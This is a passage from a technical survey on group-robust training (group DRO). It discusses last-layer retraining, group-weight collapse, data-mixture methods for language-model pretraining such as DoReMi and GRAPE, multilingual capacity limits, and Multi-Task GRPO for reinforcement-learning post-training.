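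The theory describes extremely wide networks trained for an unlimited time, and real training can be far from that limit. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) reports that the retrained last layer had not reached the maximum-margin classifier even after ten times the usual number of steps. This gap between theory and practice may help explain why group DRO beat ERM on Waterbirds even with standard training. But Zhai and colleagues cite two large benchmark studies in which reweighting and DRO methods usually failed to beat ERM on realistic data, even with early stopping.

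### What explains the success of last-layer retraining

More recent comparisons suggest that retraining one layer (DFR) works about as well as group DRO on the standard image benchmarks. *SAGE* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies for DFR of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 89.9% and 88.9% for group DRO. ERM remains far behind. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports 57.3% on the worst Waterbirds group under ERM and 85.8% after rebalancing with the true group labels.

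At first, last-layer retraining seemed to help even without group-balanced data. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reported a "free lunch" in which training on 95% of the data and retraining the last layer on the other 5% improved worst-group accuracy. The researchers balanced the classes but not the groups. Averaged over four datasets, class-balanced retraining on held-out data achieved 94% of DFR's performance, compared with 76% without class balancing.

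Hill and colleagues tried to explain this. They suspected that during ordinary training the features of each class shrink towards a single point dominated by the majority group. Retraining on unseen examples, whose features would not have shrunk, might then produce a fairer maximum-margin classifier. The evidence did not support this idea, since the features had not shrunk to a point even after more than three times the usual training, and a group's smallest margin was a poor predictor of its test accuracy.

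They then varied the size of the minority groups in both the training set and the held-out set, from 5% to 100% of the majority groups' size, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly improved on ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. When it was less balanced, retraining hurt the worst group's results. At any given balance, retraining did about as well as ERM on all the data at that balance. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell slightly as the groups approached equal size, so exact balance is not always best.

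This largely explains the gains from retraining. In the earlier experiments, the ERM networks for CelebA and CivilComments were trained with a form of class balancing that works badly when training a whole network, so retraining was compared with an unusually weak baseline. On Waterbirds, the held-out examples came from the validation set, where the groups are better balanced than in the training set.

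Retraining still has a practical advantage. Hill and colleagues found that class-balanced retraining could match the best class-balanced ERM network even when the original network was trained with a poor balancing method. A developer can therefore leave a finished network as it is, label the groups in a modest held-out set, and focus on balancing that set.

### Weights that collapse onto one group

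Even when a model cannot interpolate, group DRO can fail by giving one group nearly all the weight. Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026) reported this failure in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning*. They trained a speech model on unlabelled recordings by hiding parts of the sound and having the model predict a code for each hidden part. The codes came from four random codebooks, which gave four prediction tasks on the same recordings, and each task was treated as a group.

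At one point in training with plain worst-group weights, the four groups' losses were 3.31, 3.31, 3.29 and 3.35. The last group had all the weight, although its loss was at most 0.06 higher than any other. Group DRO's exponential update never makes a weight exactly zero, but it can come close. With a step size of 0.5, a constant loss difference of 0.06 multiplies the ratio between two groups' weights by about 8,000 in 300 rounds.

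The symptom is a weight that stays close to one while the other groups' losses stall or rise. Khan and colleagues prevent it with a penalty on weights that stray from uniform:

$$\min_f\max_q\Big\{\sum_i q_iL_i(f)-\lambda\sum_i q_i\log(kq_i)\Big\}.$$

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the weights and equal weights, which is zero when the weights are equal and grows as they become more uneven. For given losses, the best weights are proportional to $\exp(L_i/\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$ and the four losses recorded in a penalised run (3.41, 3.48, 3.42 and 3.58), this formula gives weights of 0.23, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.28, which match the published ones. The hardest group still gets the largest weight, but only slightly. The objective approaches the worst-group loss as $\lambda$ approaches zero and the plain average of the group losses as $\lambda$ grows.

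After fine-tuning for speech recognition in five languages, the model with $\lambda=1$ got 8.4% of words wrong on average. Equal weights gave 8.9%, and plain worst-group training gave 9.1%. So when the groups are about equally hard, collapse can make worst-group training worse than equal weights. These figures are averages over languages, though, and don't measure the loss on the worst codebook.

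A smaller step size for the weights also slows collapse, but collapse is sometimes correct. In the earlier example of a group with noisy labels, all the weight belongs on the noisy group if the objective is raw loss. A penalty would only hide the problem with that objective, and the developer should train on regret instead.

The penalty also has to enter the update for the group weights. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda and colleagues, 2026) trains a lung-scan classifier for eight combinations of sex and diagnosis, and adds a KL penalty to stop the group weights from collapsing. In the paper's formulas, the penalty appears in the loss that trains the model but not in the weight update. The penalty doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. If the method is implemented as written, changing the penalty's strength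 should therefore have no effect on training.

Their results look consistent with that. For women with squamous cell carcinoma, the classifier's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.53 without the penalty, and 0.33, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.32 at penalty strengths of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. This erratic pattern may be mostly variation between runs. Anyone who adds a penalty can check whether it works by logging the group weights at different strengths.

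### Groups that rarely appear in a batch

Networks train on small batches of examples, and a rare group may be missing from most of them. Johnny and colleagues count a missing group's loss as zero, so its weight shrinks whenever other groups' weights grow. Only 5 of their 734 training scans came from women with squamous cell carcinoma, and each batch held 8 scans. With purely random batches, that group would appear in about one batch in 19. When it did appear, its loss would have to be about 19 times as high as that of a group present in every batch for it to keep its share of the weight.

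Group DRO can thus underweight the group it is meant to protect. When this happens, a small group's weight falls while its loss stays high. Sampling each group equally often, as the basic algorithm does, removes this bias. But the loss of a group with only one or two examples in the batch is still very noisy, which can make the weights fluctuate sharply.

Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) found in *STaR-DRO* that standard group DRO can do harm in such conditions. They fine-tuned Llama language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to label the purpose of messages between patients and clinicians, using only 448 training messages. The groups were nine kinds of communication, and the two most common made up more than 65% of the labels. On the three smaller models, standard group DRO lowered the average F1 score by 1.9 points for the main labels and 1.6 points for the detailed ones, compared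 with ordinary fine-tuning.

Their own method tracks a running average of each group's loss, so a single unlucky batch has little influence. It raises the weight only of groups that stay hard for a long time, limits the increase, and never pushes the other groups below their normal weight. Its average F1 score was 1.1 points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning and 2.2 points higher than that of standard group DRO. These gains are small, but the method also lowered validation loss in 70 of 72 combinations of model and group, so the overall improvement is unlikely to be chance.

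### Tiny groups that the network memorises

Reweighting the training examples cannot add information that they lack. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested correction methods with very little data. Most of its datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with 8 training and 2 validation images in each minority group. In the symmetric versions, the spurious feature pointed to the wrong class in 2% of each class's images. In the asymmetric versions, it was uninformative within one class and pointed to the wrong class in 2% of the other's images.

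In seven of the nine datasets, the ERM network had 100% training accuracy on every group, but its worst-group test accuracy ranged from 1.0% to 42.1%. The researchers then applied group DRO and DFR to the finished networks. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Task and spurious feature | Version | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | Symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 |
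| Brightness of a square; background | Asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Smiling; added watermark | Symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| Smiling; added watermark | Asymmetric | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 |
| Blond hair; gender | Symmetric | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Blond hair; gender | Asymmetric | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | Symmetric | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | Asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 |
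| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | Original data | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

Group DRO, with a strong penalty, raised worst-group accuracy by 19 to 49 points on six datasets. It made little difference on the two hair-colour datasets and did slight harm on one. DFR was less reliable, but it had to reuse images the network had already memorised, and on the small datasets it had only eight images per group. It did best on the follicle images, where the smallest group had 93 images.

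Memorisation shows up as perfect training accuracy on a small group and poor accuracy on new examples from it. Regularisation and size adjustments can help, but adding examples addresses the cause. In the same study, one method created new examples by editing existing images so that the spurious feature was misleading. This raised worst-group accuracy on the symmetric squares from 1.8% to 88.3%, but lowered it on the asymmetric cancer data from 42.1% to 36.2%. The method also needs a reliable judge to label the edited images. The researchers used a model trained on balanced data in place of a human expert, but a developer with a scarce group would not have such a model.

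Tiny groups also make it hard to choose between methods. With two validation images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right 75% of the time on the group has a 56% chance of scoring 100% and a 6% chance of scoring 0%. Some methods in the study did better with noisy, automatically generated group labels than with the true ones, which Delzer and Bender attribute to unreliable model selection. A developer who can find only a few more examples of such a group should put some of them in the validation set, because otherwise there is no way to tell whether any of these remedies has worked.

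## Setting the data mixture for language-model pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model. The model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in text from web pages, code, books, scientific papers and many languages. Each source or language is a group, usually called a *domain* in this field, and the developer chooses its weight, meaning its share of the training text. Large models typically see each text only once, so they have little chance to fit every example perfectly, and the domain weights continue to affect what they learn.

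### Training weights and evaluation weights

In pretraining, the weights that produce a good model can differ from the weights that express what matters. Let $w_i$ be domain $i$'s share of the training text, $f_w$ the model that results, and $v_i$ the domain's importance when the developer judges that model. The developer then wants to solve either

$$\min_w\sum_i v_iR_i(f_w)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\min_w\max_iR_i(f_w).$$

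The two sets of weights differ because text from one domain can improve the model on another. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) cut Wikipedia's share of the training text from 9.2% to 7.0% as part of a new mixture. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a quiz based on Wikipedia, rose from 24.6% to 34.9%.

The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes setting the data mixture as two nested problems. The inner problem is to train a model on a given mixture, and the outer one is to find the mixture whose model does best on validation data. Solving this exactly would mean pretraining a full-size model for every candidate mixture, so every practical method approximates the solution.

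### What developers optimise

Published practice leans towards averages and fixed rules. The survey defines the problem with a single validation loss as the target. Chen and colleagues also list sampling in proportion to size, which gives the ERM weights, as a common default for large-scale training. Xie and colleagues report that Google tuned the weights for its GLaM and PaLM language models on a set of downstream tasks.

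Multilingual models often use *temperature sampling*. A language with share $p_i$ of the available text gets a training share proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. A temperature of $T=1$ keeps the natural shares, and higher temperatures bring them closer to equal. The survey lists temperatures of 1.43 for mBERT and mBART and 3.33 for XLM-R and mT5. If one language has 99% of the text and another has 1%, the smaller one's training share is about 4% at $T=1.43$ and 20% at $T=3.33$.

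Temperature sampling increases small languages' share of the training data whether or not the model performs badly on them, so it is not a worst-case method. The choice of temperature also does not show which measure the developers wanted to improve. The evidence on what developers optimise is therefore indirect, and the survey's list does not cover the largest current models. Still, the evidence suggests that explicit worst-case training of the mixture is mainly a research method.

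### How DoReMi chooses a mixture

DoReMi, short for Domain Reweighting with Minimax Optimization, is the best-known worst-case method. It runs group DRO on a small model and keeps the group weights instead of the model. Xie and colleagues tested it on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English-language text in 22 domains whose creators had set the default weights by judgement. The method has three steps:

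1. Train a small *reference model*, with 280 million parameters, on the default mixture.
2. Train a *proxy model* of the same size with group DRO. Each batch draws equally from all the domains. For each token, subtract the reference model's loss from the proxy's and replace negative results with zero. Average these differences within each domain, raise the weights of the domains with the largest averages, and take a gradient step on the weighted loss. At the end, average each domain's weight over all the steps.
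3. Train the full model, with 8 billion parameters, in the ordinary way on text sampled with the averaged weights.

The two small models together took 8% as much computation as the large one.

Step 2 minimises the worst *excess loss* so that a domain does not gain weight merely because its text is hard to predict. Using the proxy's raw loss instead produced a 280-million-parameter model that did worse than the default on all 22 domains, including the hardest.

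Excess loss here differs from regret because it is measured against one shared reference model rather than the best model for each domain. If the default mixture gives a domain too little weight, the reference model will do poorly on it, and the proxy may easily match that performance. DoReMi could then give the domain little weight even though the model could improve a lot on it. Running the method again with the new weights as the default may help. On Google's GLaM dataset, the weights settled after three rounds. On downstream tasks, the first round's mixture performed about as well as equal weights, and the second round's performed about as well as weights tuned on those tasks.

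Replacing negative differences with zero can also increase a domain's weight when the two models' losses differ a lot from token to token, even if the proxy is no worse on average. For example, if the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference's on one token and 0.5 lower on the next, their average losses are equal, but the domain's score is 0.25.

The worst-case objective applies only to the proxy model. The full model minimises an average loss over a fixed mixture, so its loss on its worst domain is not guaranteed to be low.

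### What the new mixture achieved

The table compares 8-billion-parameter models trained on the Pile for 200,000 steps. Loss is the average log loss per token. Accuracy is the average over five question-answering and text-completion tasks, with one worked example in each prompt.

| Source of the weights | Loss on worst domain | Average loss over domains | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.71 | 1.64 | 20.0% |
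| DoReMi, 70-million-parameter proxy | 1.63 | 1.53 | 21.1% |
| DoReMi, 150-million-parameter proxy | 1.56 | 1.52 | 22.5% |
| DoReMi, 280-million-parameter proxy | 1.46 | 1.40 | 26.6% |
| DoReMi, 1-billion-parameter proxy | 1.58 | 1.54 | 22.4% |

The model trained on the best DoReMi mixture reached the default-mixture model's final accuracy about 2.6 times as fast, in 75,000 steps. These models are weak by current standards, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest as a comparison between mixtures.

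Larger proxy models did not give better domain weights, and the researchers suspect that group DRO itself works less well in larger models. Proxies with 510 million parameters or more did worse on every domain than an ordinary model of the same size. At 1 billion parameters, the proxy's worst-domain loss was 2.11, compared with 1.94 for ordinary training on the default mixture. Group DRO therefore raised the worst-domain loss it was meant to reduce, although its domain weights were still useful for training another model.

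One possible reason is that the proxy multiplies each domain's loss by a weight, whereas for the full model the weights set how much text it is trained on from each domain. In a separate comparison, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) found in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* that changing the sampling gave a clearly lower validation loss than multiplying the losses.

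### Lower loss on every domain

Most surprisingly, the best mixture lowered the loss on all 22 domains, even though it gave 13 of them less text. ArXiv, a collection of scientific papers, went from 10.5% of the mixture to 0.36%, or from about 11 billion training tokens to 0.4 billion, but its loss still fell from 1.64 to 1.38. Pile-CC, a broad sample of web pages, went from 11% to 61%, and its loss fell slightly less, from 1.64 to 1.41.

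Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable domains need little data because the model learns them quickly, and that very random domains need little because there is not much to learn. Text from the domains in between may then help with all the others.

They illustrate the first part of this idea with three domains that share a vocabulary of three words. Domain 1 always uses the same word. Domain 2 uses the three words with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and domain 3 uses them equally often. A separate estimate for each domain starts from the guess that all three words are equally likely. After $n$ words from a domain, the expected squared error of its estimated probabilities is

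$$\frac{nH+\Delta}{(n+1)^2},$$

where $H$ measures how unpredictable the domain is and $\Delta$ is the squared distance between the starting guess and the truth. The table applies this formula to a budget of 500 words, split equally or with the weights that DoReMi found.

| Domain | Words, equal split | Error | Words, DoReMi split | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, always the same word | 167 | 0.00002 | 195 | 0.00002 |
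| 2, uneven | 167 | 0.0027 | 305 | 0.0015 |
| 3, equally likely words | 167 | 0.0040 | 0 | 0 |

Domain 1's error is about a quarter lower under DoReMi's split, though rounding hides the difference. Every domain improves, even though the domains share no information. But domain 3 benefits from having no data only because the starting guess is exactly right. Real text is never that random, so the example shows that every domain can improve at once, but not that this is what happened on the Pile.

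The results for individual domains raise some doubt about the explanation. Summaries of medical papers made up 14.6% of the mixture from the 1-billion-parameter proxy and only 1.1% of the best mixture, yet the loss on them was higher with the proxy's mixture (1.55 compared with 1.44). The best mixture also had a lower loss than the other three DoReMi mixtures on every domain, even where it included less of that domain's text. Losses also varied little between domains, ranging only from 1.58 to 1.71 under the default mixture for material as different as computer code, patents and emails. This pattern looks more like the result of the whole model training better than of a better division of the text. Transfer between domains could cause that, but so could some other difference between the training runs.

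If the result is right, the default mixture was off the Pareto frontier for that model size and amount of training. There could still be trade-offs between the best mixtures, and trade-offs did appear when the proxy and full models were the same size. The new mixture improved all 22 domains at 280 million parameters, but only 15 at 510 million, 17 at 760 million and 19 at 1 billion.

A developer can therefore look for a mixture that lowers the loss on every domain before deciding where to accept a higher loss. The developer can check whether a new mixture does this by comparing the loss on each domain as well as the average.

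### Why learned weights are unstable

The 280-million-parameter proxy gave 61% of the weight to Pile-CC and 10% to OpenWebText2, another collection of web pages. The 1-billion-parameter proxy gave 12% to Pile-CC and 33% to OpenWebText2. Xie and colleagues suggest that the search has several local optima. The weights also changed quickly during the first 50,000 training steps, so their average depends on how long the proxy trains.

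Yuan and colleagues plotted DoReMi's weights during training and found large, rapid swings. The proxy model trains on each text only once, so every update depends on a noisy sample of losses. Averaging the weights over the run hides the swings, but a stable average can require a very long run.

They also found that the ranking of domains could reverse when the amount of data increased tenfold. Curves fitted to small runs predicted the wrong losses for the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the technology forum Hacker News. This is a problem for any method that chooses weights at a small scale and uses them at a large one. Chen and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that code and mathematics can speed up learning when the budget is small but add less as training continues, while varied web text becomes more valuable. They also say that a developer who changes the architecture,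 training settings or list of domains has to rerun a proxy method like DoReMi.

Yuan and colleagues steady the weights by learning a probability distribution over mixtures. At each step, a small network takes the proxy's loss on each domain and outputs a distribution. The method draws a mixture from it, trains the proxy on a batch in those proportions, and adjusts the network to make mixtures that lower the loss on validation text more likely. The final weights are the mean of the distribution. Without the distribution, the weights swung widely, and almost all the weight ended up on one domain.

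The researchers compared mixtures of 17 Pile domains by training 1-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens each. The table shows the models' average accuracy on 13 benchmarks and the number of floating-point operations each search for a mixture required. RegMix trains many small models on different mixtures and fits a curve to predict the best mixture.

| Mixture | Average accuracy | Cost of the search |
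|---|---|---|
| Weights set by people | 45.75% | None |
| Pile-CC only | 47.83% | None |
| DoReMi | 47.94% | $2.1\times10^{18}$ |
| RegMix | 48.22% | $3.1\times10^{18}$ |
| Bayesian reweighting | 48.50% | $2.4\times10^{16}$ |

DoReMi beat the human-chosen weights by about two points but beat web text alone by only 0.1 points. Most of its advantage on these benchmarks may therefore come from using more web text, which a developer could do without any search. However, the benchmarks mostly test common sense and reading, and a model trained only on web pages could still be poor at code or patents. The Bayesian method does not protect such domains either, because its validation text came from Pile-CC and it therefore targeted loss on that domain rather than on the worst one.

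The learned weights are so unstable that a developer shouldn't read them as a measure of how much each domain matters. It seems safer to run the search more than once, add a simple mixture such as mostly web text to the candidates, and choose among them by training a medium-sized model on each.

### Choosing sources for the worst target task

DoReMi evaluates the model on the same domains that supply its training text. A developer may care more about tasks that have little or no training text of their own. *GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) addresses this case with two sets of weights, one for the sources and one for the target tasks.

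Their measure of progress on task $n$ is the fraction of its loss that one training step removes:

$$r_n=\frac{\ell_n(\theta_t)-\ell_n(\theta_{t+1})}{\ell_n(\theta_t)}.$$

If one task's loss falls from 4.0 to 3.9 and another's from 1.0 to 0.96, their rates of improvement are 2.5% and 4%. The first task is improving more slowly by this measure, although its loss fell by more. GRAPE raises the weight of the task that is improving most slowly, then raises the weights of the sources whose gradients point in a direction that would help that task. Both updates use the same kind of exponential rule as group DRO.

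Computing a gradient for every source and task takes a lot of compute, so Fan and colleagues update the weights only once every 100 steps. With seven sources and six tasks, that adds about 15% to the number of gradient computations. The method does not need a reference model, and the mixture can change as the model learns.

They report that GRAPE achieved better average results than earlier methods on six reasoning benchmarks. They also used it to choose a mixture of widely spoken languages for modelling eight languages with little text, and this mixture gave better results than the others they tried. Because the target tasks steer the training, these results do not show how well the mixture works for tasks outside the target set.

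A task can also improve slowly because its loss is already near the lowest achievable value, rather than because it has been neglected. Suppose a task's loss is 2.0 and no model could get it below 1.9. The loss can fall by only 5% more, so progress will soon slow and GRAPE will give the task more weight when more data can help it least. Dividing by the current loss adjusts for scale but not for the loss that no model can remove, whereas DoReMi's reference model at least gives a rough idea of how low the loss can go. Fan and colleagues prove that GRAPE converges under assumptions that include strong convexity, which they acknowledge does not hold for language models.

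### Languages as a test of capacity

A model that serves many languages has to divide its parameters and training text among them. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the *curse of multilinguality*. Since a model can usually tell which language a text is in, a conflict between languages is a sign that the model has too little capacity or too little data, and the remedy depends on which is lacking.

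Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. In the part that tested capacity, they trained on up to 50 languages in equal amounts and fitted this formula for the loss on one language:

$$L(K,N,D)=L_\infty+A\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}}+B\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens in that language. $L_\infty$ is the loss that no model could avoid, the middle term is the loss from limited capacity, and the last term is the loss from limited data. The fitted exponents on the number of languages are $\phi=0.11$ and $\psi=-0.04$. Because $\phi$ is positive, the loss from limited capacity rises as languages are added. Each language also needs slightly less text of its own, since the model learns something useful for it from the others,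 which is why $\psi$ is negative.

Under the formula, serving four times as many languages without raising the loss on any of them requires 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many total tokens. Each language then has 32% less text, and training takes about 3.8 times as much computation. Working backwards from these multipliers gives $\alpha\approx0.45$ and $\beta\approx0.15$.

With these exponents, we can calculate what happens if the developer adds languages but keeps the model the same size. Suppose the original model had the best balance of parameters and data for its computing budget, and the number of languages then quadruples.

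| Training text | Loss from limited capacity | Loss from limited data | Total avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount per language | Up 16% | Down 5% | About the same |
| Same amount in total | Up 16% | Up 16% | Up 16% |

So most of the harm from adding languages comes from having less text for each. Sharing the model's capacity also does harm, but the benefit of learning from other languages roughly offsets it. In a model that is small for its amount of data, the capacity term would be a larger part of the loss, and adding languages would do harm even if the amount of text for each stayed the same.

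The formula describes a typical language, not the worst-served one. It also assumes equal amounts of text for each language, but many languages don't have enough. In the dataset behind the experiments, English had 2.8 trillion tokens and Swahili had 770 million. Longpre and colleagues also measured how pairs of languages affect each other. Languages with the same script or family helped each other more, though the benefit was often one-sided, and Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. For pairs that interfered with each other, the harm shrank as the model grew, which is further evidence that capacity is part of the problem.

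#### When adding languages does little harm

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, tested the same question with models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters. They first varied the share of English in a 30-language mixture while holding the total at 100 billion tokens. The other languages' average loss stayed about the same until English reached roughly 40% of the text, then rose. They then kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top. This time the other languages' loss did not rise even with 60% English, so the earlier rise came from reducing the amount of text in those languages rather than from the presence of English.

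They then raised the number of languages from 25 to 400 while keeping English at 40 billion of 100 billion tokens. With the other languages in their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. With a temperature of 3.3, the loss on English rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the loss on other languages rose by up to about 0.1. The rise was smaller when the languages already in the mixture kept the same amount of text.

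Foroutan and colleagues conclude that performance suffers because of limited model capacity and poor-quality text, not because of the number of languages. Sampling at a high temperature repeats or favours text from rare languages, which is often noisy. Their results fit the formula above, but the test in natural proportions is an easy one because the 375 added languages are the rarest and take little text from the rest. Their small share limits the harm to other languages, but it may also leave the model performing poorly on the added ones, and an average weighted towards the larger languages would hardly show this.

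They also tried introducing languages in stages, for example by starting with English alone. The order changed the losses during training, but the languages added later ended up with about the same loss with or without staging. Staging therefore doesn't look like a substitute for more text or a larger model.

#### When adding languages still hurts

Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, found that adding languages hurt performance much more in a tiny model. The task was to turn informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard ones. Rahbar trained a network with 1.49 million parameters in 390 runs, covering every number of languages from one to twelve. The score was the share of the possible improvement over unchanged text that the network achieved.

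The average score over ten languages peaked at 0.316 with two training languages and fell 40%, to 0.191, with all twelve. English fell from 0.384 on its own to 0.088. When Rahbar kept the total training data fixed, the average drop was about 52%. The other two languages, Spanish and Italian, had too few examples of non-standard words for the model to be useful, and they did better when trained with more languages.

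Rahbar attributes the decline to many languages sharing one small model, but does not separate the effect of having too few parameters from the effect of training less on each language. Even when the data grew with the number of languages, each run had at most 8,000 steps of 256 words. That is enough for 58 passes through the English data alone, but only about seven through all twelve datasets combined. Less training on each language could therefore explain part of the drop. The model was also about a thousand times smaller than those of Foroutan and colleagues and had no pretraining, so the result is a warning about very small models and can't be used to estimate the effect in large ones.

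Developers can test whether a multilingual model lacks capacity or text by adding languages while keeping the amount of text and the number of passes for each existing language the same. If performance on the existing languages drops and a larger model restores it, the problem was capacity. If performance drops only when the total amount of text is fixed, the model needs more text in those languages, and changing the mixture weights would only move the shortage from one language to another.

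## Post-training on several tasks and on people with different preferences

After pretraining, developers train a language model further to solve problems correctly and give answers people like. This post-training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Here, a group can be a task, such as logic puzzles, or a set of people who like the same kind of answer. If we treat a group's risk as the negative of its average reward, a minimax model makes the lowest average reward of any group as high as possible.

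### Prompts that teach the model nothing

A common algorithm is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The "group" in its name is a set of answers to one prompt. The model writes $G$ answers, which earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt gives no gradient.

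Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and the model is right with probability $p$. All $G$ answers to a prompt then earn the same reward with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With eight answers, this probability is 0.8% when $p=0.5$ but 66% when $p$ is 0.05 or 0.95, so most prompts from very hard and very easy tasks give no gradient. If a developer draws equally from two tasks, and 10% of the first task's prompts and 70% of the second's give no gradient, the first task supplies 75% of the prompts that give one.

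The sampling weights may not have been chosen deliberately either. *GoLongRL* (2026) points out that when prompts are drawn uniformly from a pooled dataset, each task is weighted by its share of the data, as in ERM. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards prompts that give no gradient and draws replacements, but tasks that lose many prompts can still be underrepresented.

### Multi-Task GRPO

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, set out to raise the lowest reward without giving up too much of the average. Let $J_k$ be the average reward on task $k$ of $K$. They start with the aim of maximising the average of the $J_k$ while keeping any two tasks within $\varepsilon$ of each other, then replace it with

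$$\max_\theta\min_z\Big\{\sum_k z_kJ_k(\theta)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_k\Big|z_k-\frac1K\Big|\Big\},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and the weights $z_k$ are non-negative and sum to one. Shifting weight from a task to the worst one lowers this expression only if the task's reward is more than $\varepsilon$ above the lowest reward, $J_{\min}$. The inner minimum is therefore

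$$\frac1K\sum_k\min\{J_k,\;J_{\min}+\varepsilon\}.$$

This is the average reward after capping each task's reward at $\varepsilon$ above the lowest. It equals the lowest reward when $\varepsilon=0$ and the plain average when $\varepsilon$ is large. The original limit on gaps could favour reducing reward on the better tasks, but this version does not, because extra reward on a good task never lowers the objective.

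With $\varepsilon=0$, training collapsed onto one task, as can happen with group DRO, because the minimum is reached by putting all the weight on the task with the lowest reward. The worst task's weight rose to nearly one and stayed there until another task became worse. One of the three tasks got almost no weight after the early steps.

The final algorithm therefore also considers recent progress. It gives each task a score,

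$$s_k=I_k+\lambda J_k,$$

where $I_k$ is the change in the task's GRPO objective over the last step, and raises the weight of tasks whose score is below the weighted average. For example, task A might have a reward of 0.30 and an improvement of 0.05, and task B a reward of 0.35 and no improvement. With $\lambda=0.2$, the scores are 0.11 and 0.07, which favours the stalled task B. With $\lambda=1.2$, they are 0.41 and 0.42, which favours A, the task with the lower reward.

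Group DRO would use the training loss in place of $J_k$. Ramesh and colleagues use the reward because the GRPO loss can be zero both when every answer is wrong and when every answer is right.

A sampler then applies the weights by setting how many useful prompts each task should supply. It discards prompts that give no gradient and keeps drawing until each task has enough or it reaches a limit. It also draws more from tasks that usually lose many prompts, about four times as many if a task loses three quarters of them.

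#### Results on three and nine tasks

Ramesh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown (combining numbers to reach a target), Zebra (logic puzzles) and ARC (inferring a rule from examples). The table shows what each part of the method contributes.

| Method | Worst-task accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| Adaptive weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
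| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Sampler only, equal weights | 54.6% | 68.9% |

The full method reached 58.8% on the worst task with $\lambda=0.25$, and its average was also higher than DAPO's. Most of the gain over GRPO thus came without any worst-case objective. Adaptive weights added about four points to the sampler's result alone, but they lowered the average by eight points when used without the sampler. In that run, ARC had a mean weight of about 0.80 but supplied only about 45% of the useful prompts.

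The nine-task test used easy, medium and hard versions of the same three tasks. With $\lambda=1.2$, worst-task accuracy was 46.3%, which was 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. With 200 test problems per task, an accuracy near 46% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the lead over DAPO is much less certain than the lead over GRPO. Raising $\lambda$ improved worst-task accuracy but lowered the average. With small values of $\lambda$, accuracy was higher than DAPO's on the hard tasks and lower on the easy ones. Training on the three task families one after another reached at most 41.1%, and the model partly forgot the earlier ones.

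Multi-Task GRPO also improved worst-task accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, ARC, chemistry and physics. Worst-task accuracy was 15.0% with GRPO, 25.0% with DAPO and 37.6% with Multi-Task GRPO at $\lambda=0.2$. Multi-Task GRPO matched DAPO's final worst-task accuracy after 5.5 hours of training, while DAPO took 13.3 hours. In the three-task experiment, each Multi-Task GRPO step took about 10% longer than a DAPO step.

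Like GRAPE, the method would keep giving more weight to a task the model cannot learn, while the sampler searched for useful prompts where few exist. Training on each task alone first can reveal such a task. *PAC* (2026) treats the tasks as arms of a multi-armed bandit and uses rewards and advantages to estimate which one to sample next. This can shift training away from tasks the model cannot learn, but the task it favours may not be the one with the worst performance.

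### Difficulty levels as groups

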